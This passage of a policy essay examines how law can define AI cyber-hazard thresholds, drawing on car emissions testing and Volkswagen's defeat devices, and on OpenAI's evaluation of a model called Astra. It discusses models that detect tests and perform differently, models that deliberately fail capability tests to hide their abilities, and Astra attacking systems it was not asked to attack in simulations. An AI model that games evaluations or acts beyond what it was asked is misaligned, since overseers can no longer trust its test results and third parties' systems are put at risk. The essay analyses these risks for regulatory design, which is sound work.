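But the test can no longer rank the leading models. A model that solves 98 tasks may be barely able to solve the hardest of them, while one that solves 99 may be capable of attacks far harder than any in the set. In the Rasch model, a standard method for analysing test scores, a task gives p(1 − p) units of information about ability, where p is the chance of solving it. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so comparing two models that solve about 99% of tasks takes roughly 25 times as many tasks as comparing two that solve half, for the same precision.

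A saturated test also cannot locate the next threshold. If a second set of duties should begin when a model can defeat an actively defended network, no score between 98 and 100 on an undefended network marks that point. The EU Code requires a tier above the developer's current model, so a developer whose models have saturated its tests needs new tests before outsiders can check that tier.

### What happened to a fixed emissions test

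European car regulation shows what can happen when a test stays the same for decades. Carmakers measured official fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions on the New European Driving Cycle, which a car completes on rollers in a laboratory. This made results reproducible and comparable, which are also the main advantages of a fixed cyber test. Regulators last amended the cycle in the 1990s and began to replace it in 2017, according to *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT).

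In 2009 the EU set binding CO2 limits, with penalties, based on the laboratory results. Official emissions then fell about three times as fast as before, and carmakers met the 2015 target two years early. Tietge and colleagues compared the official figures with records from about 1.3 million cars on the road:

| New cars in the EU | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official CO2, grams per kilometre | 170 | 119 | Down 30% |
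| Gap between road and official figures | 8% | 39% | Up 31 points |
| Implied CO2 on the road, grams per kilometre | about 184 | about 165 | Down 10% |

The last row is the official average multiplied by the gap, so it is approximate. It suggests that about two-thirds of the improvement on paper did not occur in real driving. The timing fits Goodhart's law fairly well. ICCT (2016) found that the gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015, after penalties were tied to the results. But the gap had begun to grow earlier, so the penalties can't be the only cause.

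Carmakers could do much of this legally. ICCT (2013) reported that they appeared to take advantage of tolerances permitted in the test. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model. A cyber test with loose settings would invite the same behaviour. If the law allowed any budget between 50 and 100 million tokens, a developer hoping for a low score would choose 50 million.

Volkswagen broke US law on a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. It sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

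The exact test that made this cheating possible also made it provable. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Officials alleged in the violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, that these inputs "precisely track" the federal test procedure. If the law had merely required "reasonably clean" engines, there would have been no procedure for the software to match, and Volkswagen could have argued about what "reasonably" meant. Instead, it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

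Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests in the laboratory, so a law that required only a passing result would have been of little use. The Clean Air Act also prohibits "defeat devices" that bypass a car's emissions controls. A cyber definition should likewise pair its exact test with a broader rule that forbids developers from making a model perform differently because it is being tested.

### The tests that followed

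A week after the first violation notice, EPA wrote to carmakers that it was adding evaluations to its usual tests to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The EU introduced Real Driving Emissions tests, in which a car carries portable measuring equipment through ordinary traffic. Software can't easily distinguish such a test from a normal journey. These tests cover pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, but the official CO2 figure still comes from a laboratory.

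The EU also replaced the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one, which made the official figures much more accurate. In 2018 the gap was 7.7% under the new procedure and 32.7% under the old one, according to ICCT (2024). But by 2022 the gap under the new procedure had grown to 14.1%. That is an increase of about 1.6 points a year, not much slower than the 1.9 points a year that Tietge and colleagues' figures imply for the old cycle.

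Enforcement made a difference too. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) found that the gap grew comparatively little in the United States, where officials retested cars throughout their lives and fined companies for misstated figures. The EU had no central authority to impose fines or order recalls, and its gap grew most. Yet Volkswagen's software went undetected in the United States for years. Retesting with the same procedure can catch a company that stretches the tolerances, but not software that recognises the procedure.

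### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison with car tests holds for any fixed cyber test that developers know in detail and have a financial stake in. A model, like a car, can perform differently inside and outside the test, and the results of a new test will start to drift from real-world performance as soon as companies adapt to it.

Europe's experience with car emissions tests is less useful as a guide to measuring the drift between test results and real-world outcomes. ICCT could plot the emissions gap because drivers recorded how much fuel they bought. Nobody has comparable records of what attackers achieve with each AI model, so a regulator's tests could be as far off as Europe's were without the regulator knowing.

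On-road testing doesn't transfer easily either, because a tester can't let a model attack real companies to see what happens. The nearest equivalents are expert trials on real products, attacks on a company's network with the owner's consent, and monitoring of how people use a released model. Each covers only part of what happens outside the laboratory.

Responsibility is also less clear. Volkswagen installed its software deliberately, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. A ban limited to intentional cheating wouldn't cover this. The law could require developers to report and correct any difference they find between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, whatever caused it. It could reserve the heaviest penalties for developers who created the difference on purpose.

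Commercial incentives offer some protection that car regulators lacked. A carmaker could sell the same car whatever its exhaust contained, but AI developers want customers to know how good their models are at programming and security work. A company would look foolish if it advertised a model's skill at finding software flaws and then reported that it had failed an easy hacking test. This protection doesn't apply to models that a company keeps for its own use.

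### Secret tasks

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that some distortion is unavoidable whenever people apply a metric. The drafter can slow this distortion, but most ways of doing so make the law less predictable for the companies it covers. Those companies are owed fair notice of where the legal limit is, but not necessarily a copy of the test questions.

Keeping the tasks secret protects against contamination and makes it harder to train a model to fail them. Secrecy is compatible with fair notice if the regulator publishes the abilities it tests, the conditions, the scoring rules, the pass mark and some sample tasks. This is much like a driving test, where learners know which manoeuvres they may have to perform but not the route.

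The tasks may stay secret for only one test, because if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record them. To prevent this, the regulator would need a copy of the model on its own machines, which companies will resist for security reasons, or an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep the records. Publishing each set of tasks after its last use would let outside researchers look for broken ones, but too late to affect decisions already based on that set.

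### Rotation

Regularly replacing some of the tasks limits the damage from a leak. OpenAI did this when it tested Astra on newer flaws after becoming concerned about contamination in ExploitBench. It had also changed its cyber tests at five launches between April 2025 and February 2026, adding simulated networks and removing trivial puzzles. A company can replace tasks whenever it likes, but a regulator that did so without adjusting the pass mark could move the legal line without telling anyone.

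To keep the standard equally strict when new tasks replace old ones, the regulator can run several reference models on both sets. If they average 45% on the old set and 35% on the new one, the new set is harder, and a pass mark of 50% should fall to about 40%. This simple adjustment works only when the scores are well away from 0% and 100%. The reference models must also have finished training before the old tasks became public. Otherwise contamination would make the old set look easier than it was, and the regulator would lower the pass mark too far.

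With that adjustment, rotating the tasks only slightly reduces fair notice. A developer doesn't know next year's tasks, but the ability that triggers its duties stays the same. The regulator should publish the reference scores so that the developer can challenge the calculation.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces someone to review a test that officials might otherwise leave unchanged for twenty years. However, companies would know when the law will change but not what will replace it. The period is also hard to choose. Even eighteen months, which is short for legislation, could be far too long for a test on which scores rise by 49 points in three months. It would be safer to require a review after a year or as soon as any model scores 90%, whichever comes first.

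The rule for what happens when a test expires matters more than the expiry date. Keeping the old test in force as a minimum until a new one is ready is better than ending the duties or applying them to every model. Ending them would give companies a reason to delay the replacement, while applying them to every model would burden harmless ones because officials missed a deadline. A model that genuinely succeeds at the old test has still reached its threshold, even if the test can't measure how far beyond it the model has gone.

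### Delegated power to update the test

A legislature can define the danger a test must address and let an agency choose the tasks and pass mark. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission this kind of power over the compute threshold and the benchmarks that supplement it, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object. California's technology department, by contrast, can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions.

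Delegation is the fastest legal route and the most open to abuse. An agency that could change the pass mark overnight could target one company the day before a launch. The legislature can prevent this by requiring the agency to publish its evidence and a draft, take comments, and apply a new pass mark only to models whose final testing begins at least 90 days later. The agency could replace tasks without the 90-day wait if it used reference models to show that the pass mark still represented the same level of capability.

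Ninety days is still a long time if AI advances as fast as it did in late 2025. An agency may need an emergency power to act sooner if it finds that a test has missed a serious danger. It could then immediately order further testing or a short delay, but it shouldn't fine a company for having relied on the published pass mark.

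## Writing a definition that joins a fixed test to judgment

An emergency power brings in human judgment only after a test has failed. A drafter can also write judgment into the definition from the start and use the test only for cases where it works well. The EU and OpenAI already do this in several ways.

### A test that shifts the burden of proof

Under a rebuttable presumption, a court or regulator accepts a conclusion once a stated fact is established, unless the affected party proves otherwise. The EU's AI Act uses one to decide which models carry systemic risk. The underlying standard is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but arguing this for every release would take a long time. The Commission therefore presumes that a model meets the standard if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to its guidelines (reproduced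 in PPC Land, 2025).

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or expecting to, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. They can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but the burden is on them to show from the model's capabilities that it poses none, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects what the model can do, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If it rejects the argument, the model counts as a systemic-risk model from the moment it met the legal conditions, so a developer gains little by prolonging the dispute.

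The presumption makes the regulator's case much easier to prove. The regulator has to establish one number, and the developer, which has the model and the test records, has to supply the rest of the evidence. The developer also has to persuade the regulator with that evidence, whereas under a vague definition a memo concluding that the model gives no "meaningful" help may be enough to defeat the regulator.

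The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is only loosely connected to danger. If the threshold soon covers hundreds of models, as the chairs of the European Commission's Code of Practice warned, most rebuttals will concern harmless models. If 300 developers contested the presumption and each case took an official 30 working days, the work would occupy about 41 full-time staff of the 100 the chairs wanted for the whole safety unit. The chairs' suggestions included raising the threshold, creating a fast and reliable way to contest it, and exploring thresholds based on capability.

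A cyber definition can keep the presumption but trigger it when a model takes over a simulated network, which is much closer to the danger than training compute is. The drafter should also limit rebuttals. A developer should be free to argue that the model succeeded only because of a fault in the range, such as the router mistake in AISI's Zero Energy, but not that its safeguards prevent misuse, because the definition decides whether the developer must have those safeguards.

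### A test that can only rule danger out

OpenAI uses some of its tests only to help rule out that a threshold has been reached. According to its governance framework, doing well on these tests "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, explains the difference. In an invented case, experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can take over a well-defended company network. Testers try it on an undefended one. A model with the dangerous ability would succeed there 95% of the time, but a model without it would succeed 40% of the time. If the model succeeds, the probability that it has the ability is:

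(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 37%

If it fails, the probability is:

(0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 2%

The law can exempt models that fail the test, since failure is nearly conclusive evidence that a model isn't a cyber hazard. It can send models that pass to experts, who would judge whether they are hazardous, because passing doesn't settle that.

The 2% figure holds only if the model tried to pass the test. If some dangerous models hide what they can do, so that a model with the ability fails 35% of the time, then a model that fails still has about a 13% chance of having the ability. A rule-out test therefore needs the checks for deliberate failure described in the previous section.

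### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold. It had come to this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and several days of tests. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. The announcement contained no test scores.

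Models had saturated the tests that OpenAI used for the High threshold, so OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench and turned to harder tests such as ExploitBench. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, the patch that fixed it and debugging tools, but no example of an attack. It earns credit for up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own. The model receives full credit for a flaw if it runs its own code in any of five attempts.

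Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. But that score might be too high. In the logs of one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw from 2024, used that instead, and still received full credit.

OpenAI built a replacement set from 20 severe V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training cutoff. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used fewer tokens.

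Neither set could establish that Astra was Critical, because V8 is only one component of a browser. So OpenAI's experts gave Astra a real browser and the core of a real operating system, with their source code and ordinary research tools. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed up to 12 hours for the operating system. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical.

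An automatic scorer would have recorded a success after 29 hours. It took specialists to notice that the target was too easy and to set a fairer one.

The evidence was mixed. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had no published formula for weighing these results against those of its own experts. It set provisional pass marks for some of its biological tests after surveying 14 outside experts, but gave none in its account of the cyber tests.

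### What an outside enforcer could have verified

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release and restrict their market access, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). That was five days before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra.

An enforcer with access to the model could have rerun ExploitBench, which is public, and would probably have got the same 100% score with the same contamination. It would have needed OpenAI's help to obtain the company's replacement set, but it could have built a similar one because the software flaws in that set had already been disclosed.

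The expert trials would have been hard to repeat, because Astra took many hours to find the flaws, but fairly easy to check. Someone would only need to run the finished attack against the official release in a sealed laboratory and see whether it takes control. OpenAI withheld the product names from the public but reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who could have confirmed them.

The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and nobody could have verified that this evidence met that wording. The published successes against hardened targets covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the stricter classification, so nobody had much reason to challenge it. If the company had kept Astra at High, citing Irregular's result and arguing that two products aren't many, an enforcer would have struggled to prove it wrong.

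In that dispute, a presumption triggered by working attacks on two hardened products would have required the enforcer to confirm only the two attacks. OpenAI would then have had to explain why they did not show that Astra was dangerous.

The EU Code would have given the enforcer some more information. Signatories must send the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting a model's risks, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. After release, they must also give independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. These duties would help an enforcer find a weak argument, but the enforcer would still have to decide what "many" means.

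### Recording how experts reach a judgment

"Holistic judgment" is hard to review because outsiders can't tell how much weight each piece of evidence received. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a way to write the judgment down by estimating probabilities with a Bayesian network. The researchers object to thresholds that treat a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous.

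To build a network, the analysts list the factors that matter, such as a model's ability, its availability to criminals and the strength of defences. Each factor becomes a node with a small number of possible states. The analysts draw an arrow from one node to another wherever the first affects the second. They give every starting node a probability, and every other node a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, software uses Bayes's rule to update every estimate that the evidence affects.

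The earlier example of the undefended network can be drawn as a Bayesian network with two nodes. Experts could add a third node for a trial against real products. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability would succeed in the trial 70% of the time, and a model without it 5% of the time. If the model passes both the easy test and the trial, the probability that it has the ability rises from 37% to 89%. If it passes the easy test but fails the trial, the probability drops from 37% to 16%.

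The network also shows how much a disagreement matters. An expert who started at 50% instead of 20% would reach 97% after two successes, so the two experts would probably agree on what to do. If the trial failed, the expert who started at 50% would be at 43% and the other at 16%, and a court could see that the gap came from their starting assumptions, not from how they read the tests.

When data are scarce, the researchers suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small number of observations. If an expert expects a 30% success rate and that estimate is given the weight of ten observations, it counts as 3 successes in 10 trials. If 20 real trials then produce 12 successes, the combined estimate is 15 in 30, or 50%.

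A network can also include dangers that hacking tests leave out. The researchers' main example is phishing, which they divide into convincing content, choice of targets, automation and attack volume. In one experiment they cite, automated emails based on research about each target got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as emails written by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. They also cite counts of phishing attacks that roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. That comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

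The researchers acknowledge serious limits. Simple networks often reduce an attack to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. Somebody has to keep the network up to date. Security companies may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against, and there is no record of catastrophic AI attacks to compare the result with. The arithmetic can also make experts overconfident. If the easy test and the expert trial share a fault, counting them as independent evidence makes the 89% figure too high.

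Even with a network, the law still needs a threshold, because a developer either has to install safeguards or doesn't. Somebody must decide whether a 20% chance of danger is enough to require them, which the researchers call "a societal, not statistical, challenge". The method is therefore most useful for making a panel show its reasoning, after the legislature has set the probability at which duties begin.

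### Leaving a safety margin

The European Commission's Code requires a safety margin that accounts for three uncertainties: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may have missed something, and the safeguards may fail. One factor the Code mentions is the accuracy of similar past assessments, which a developer can measure.

Suppose a developer retests its last four models six months after release, using the best tools that have appeared since, and they score 8, 12, 15 and 15 points higher than at release. A margin of 15 points would have covered all four, so if the threshold is 50%, the developer should act when a model scores 35%. The drafter should require the developer to publish the margin before testing, because otherwise it could choose a margin that gives the result it wants.

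OpenAI builds a margin into some of its biological tests by counting every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI reported that this raised Astra's score on one test of laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%, above the pass mark of 80%. The adjustment may overstate what Astra knows, because the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong, but it prevents a model from appearing harmless merely because it refused to answer.

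A margin can correct only for a score that is too low, so it can't reveal an ability the test doesn't measure, such as persuasion.

### Several triggers, any one of which is enough

A definition needs more than one trigger to cover different kinds of danger. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposed a "dual trigger" for classifying models under the AI Act. The trigger combines tests of general capability with safety benchmarks that test directly for harmful behaviour, because a very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous and a less capable one may be. The EU's Joint Research Centre published the study, but it presents an outside expert's view, not the Commission's position.

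To limit the cost, every model would first take a cheap test of general capability, with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a set level, or are intended for sensitive uses, would then take more expensive tests for particular dangers, including cyber offence. A group of experts from several fields would set that level and replace outdated tests. Vanschoren suggests updating the safety benchmarks every six months.

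The proposal is less clear about whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. Vanschoren recommends classifying models on a combination of capability and harmful tendencies, but also wants safety benchmarks to catch dangerous models that are not among the most capable. Suppose each trigger catches 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A definition that requires either trigger would catch 91% of dangerous models and 19% of harmless ones, while a definition that requires both would catch 49% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones.

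For cyber hazard, either the fixed test or judgment should be enough, at least to bring in the experts. The extra false alarms then take up some of the experts' time but don't require long release delays.

The design also needs two changes to suit cyber. A small model built for hacking might do badly on a test of general capability and never reach the cyber tests, so the first stage should include a cheap cyber test. Some safety benchmarks measure how well a model resists requests for dangerous help. A developer could pass these by training the model to refuse, and those safeguards would again exempt the model from the duty to have them. A better second trigger would be evidence that the model attacks systems nobody asked it to attack, as Astra did in AISI's simulations. Because such results vary so much with the situation, they should lead to expert review and not directly to costly duties.

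### A model clause with a residual power

No list of triggers will cover everything. The AI Act therefore lets the Commission classify a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The model must have equivalent capabilities or impact, judged by criteria in an annex, according to the text in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Without such a clause, a developer could learn from the list of tests which dangers it may safely ignore.

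A cyber definition could combine all these designs in five paragraphs:

1. These duties apply to any model that could carry out an attack on well-protected critical systems, or seriously help someone else to do so.
2. A model is exempt if, in 100 attempts with its safeguards off, it never takes over the undefended range and never gets past step 24 of 32.
3. The regulator shall presume that a model is within paragraph 1 if it takes over the defended range in at least 20 of 100 attempts. The developer may prove otherwise, but may not rely on its safeguards.
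4. For every other model, three independent experts shall decide within 30 days whether there is at least a 25% chance that it is within paragraph 1. They shall publish their reasons. The developer may not release the model before they decide.
5. The regulator may apply the duties to an exempt model if repeatable evidence shows that it is within paragraph 1 because of an ability that the tests do not measure. The order expires after 12 months unless the regulator has added a test for that ability.

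A schedule would specify the budget, tools and versions of the two ranges. Step 24 leaves a safety margin, because a model that stops there would have to get a third further to finish. The 20 takeovers and the 25% are political choices, and a legislature could reasonably pick other figures.

Three invented models show how the clause would work. The first, Wren, never takes over the undefended range or gets past step 14, so it is exempt as soon as the testing ends, and no expert has to review it. If a university team later shows repeatedly that Wren can get into protected networks by persuading helpdesk staff to reset passwords, the regulator can use paragraph 5.

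Rook takes over the undefended range 45 times and the defended one 8 times. Under a pure test with a pass mark of 20 on the defended range, the duties would not apply to it. The experts find that Rook broke into a fully patched browser in a longer trial. They put the chance that it is dangerous at 60%, so the duties apply. If they had traced all 8 takeovers to a fault in the range and found nothing else, they could have cleared Rook within the month.

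Kite takes over the defended range 70 times. A pure test, pure judgment and the combined clause should all cover Kite, but they require different proof. Under pure judgment, the regulator has to show that Kite gives "serious" help while the developer's experts deny it. The combined clause requires the regulator to prove only the 70 takeovers, and the developer has to explain them.

To compare the designs, suppose 50 models reach the regulator. Thirty have low scores like Wren, and one of these is dangerous because of an ability the test doesn't cover. Fourteen are uncertain cases like Rook, and five of these are dangerous. Six have high scores like Kite, and five of these are dangerous. Suppose also that experts judge the clear cases correctly, including the model with the untested ability, but get one in five uncertain cases wrong.

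| | Pure test | Pure judgment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed, of 11 | 6 | 1 | 2, or 1 if the regulator uses paragraph 5 |
| Harmless models caught, of 39 | 1 | About 2 | About 3, or 2 if the developer of the harmless high scorer rebuts the presumption |
| Expert reviews | 0 | 50 | 14, plus any rebuttals |
| What the regulator must prove | The score | That the model gives serious help | The score, or that the panel reached its decision properly |

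On these assumptions, combining a fixed test with judgment is no more accurate than judgment alone, and may be slightly less accurate. Its advantages are that experts review far fewer models and that the regulator can prove its case against the highest-scoring ones. Judgment alone also looks good here because the experts are independent and have time to examine all 50 models. It would probably miss more if the developers' own staff made the decisions shortly before a launch.

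### Whether the residual clause swallows the rule

If a regulator can apply the duties to a model whatever its score, the tests might seem pointless. A company could test Wren carefully, get a low score, and still face an order because officials were nervous.

Paragraph 5 limits this in three ways. The regulator needs evidence that others can reproduce, so a worrying newspaper story isn't enough. The ability must be one that the tests don't measure, so officials can't use the paragraph just because they dislike a score. The 12-month limit also gives the regulator a reason to write a test for each new danger, so the rule covers more over time.

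The order should apply only from the day the regulator makes it. Under the AI Act's compute presumption, a developer whose rebuttal fails has duties dating from when its model met the conditions, which is fair because a developer can estimate its own compute. But it can't know in advance that officials will identify a danger nobody has tested for, so the regulator shouldn't fine it for the period before the order.

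If the regulator used paragraph 5 for ten of the 30 low scorers, the objection would be right in practice, and the legislature should replace the tests. Publishing the number of orders each year would make such frequent use easy to see.

### Whether the experts can stay independent

Few people can judge whether a model can break into a hardened browser, and many of them work, have worked or hope to work for AI companies. The chairs of the EU Code praised AISI for hiring technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such hiring brings in the necessary skill, but it also means regulators and developers recruit from the same small group, so an expert who rules against a company may be ruling against a former colleague or a future employer.

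The regulator can reduce the risk by drawing the three experts at random from a standing list, excluding anyone with recent financial ties to the developer, and paying them the same whatever they decide. It can also compare each expert's past estimates with later evidence. If an expert gave each of ten models a 10% chance of being dangerous and four turned out to be, the regulator should stop appointing that expert. This comparison takes time and is possible only when later evidence shows whether the models were dangerous.

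The fixed tests limit how much harm a biased panel can do. The panel can't impose duties on Wren, because paragraph 2 exempts that model. It decides on Kite only if the developer produces evidence strong enough to rebut the presumption, and the regulator could give that decision to a court instead. The panel's bias matters most for models like Rook, so it needs to publish its reasons in those cases, and both the developer and the regulator need a right of appeal.

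### Whether "cannot rule out" will soon cover every model

This objection is largely right about the most advanced models. OpenAI has already been unable to rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex and Critical for Astra. Before long, every leading model will probably take over an undefended range at least once. None of them will then qualify for the exemption in paragraph 2, so the experts will have to examine them all.

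The definition needs to state how low the chance of danger must be to "rule out" that a model is dangerous, and developers need a realistic way to get below that number. In the earlier example, a model that succeeded in the easy test had a 37% chance of being dangerous, which fell to 16% when it failed the expert trial. That result takes it below the 25% line in paragraph 4. If the law instead required a chance below 5%, the model would remain under the duties, and hardly any model that had done well on the easy test could ever leave them.

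The experts' decision also needs a time limit. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a decision on Astra, which suggests that a 30-day limit is demanding but possible. If the experts miss the deadline, the safer default is for the duties to apply until they decide. The regulator should pay for any extra experts so that the developer isn't waiting on an understaffed panel.

The number of reviews need not grow as fast as the number of models. The EU Code already excuses developers from giving outside evaluators access to a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A panel could reuse its findings on an earlier model for a new one that differs little from it, and spend its time on models with new capabilities.

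If the experts still find that nearly every leading model could seriously help an attacker, the duties should cover nearly all of them, because a model is no less dangerous when other companies sell similar ones. The definition would then no longer distinguish between leading models, so the legislature would need to add a higher tier with stricter duties and keep the existing safeguards for the models below it.
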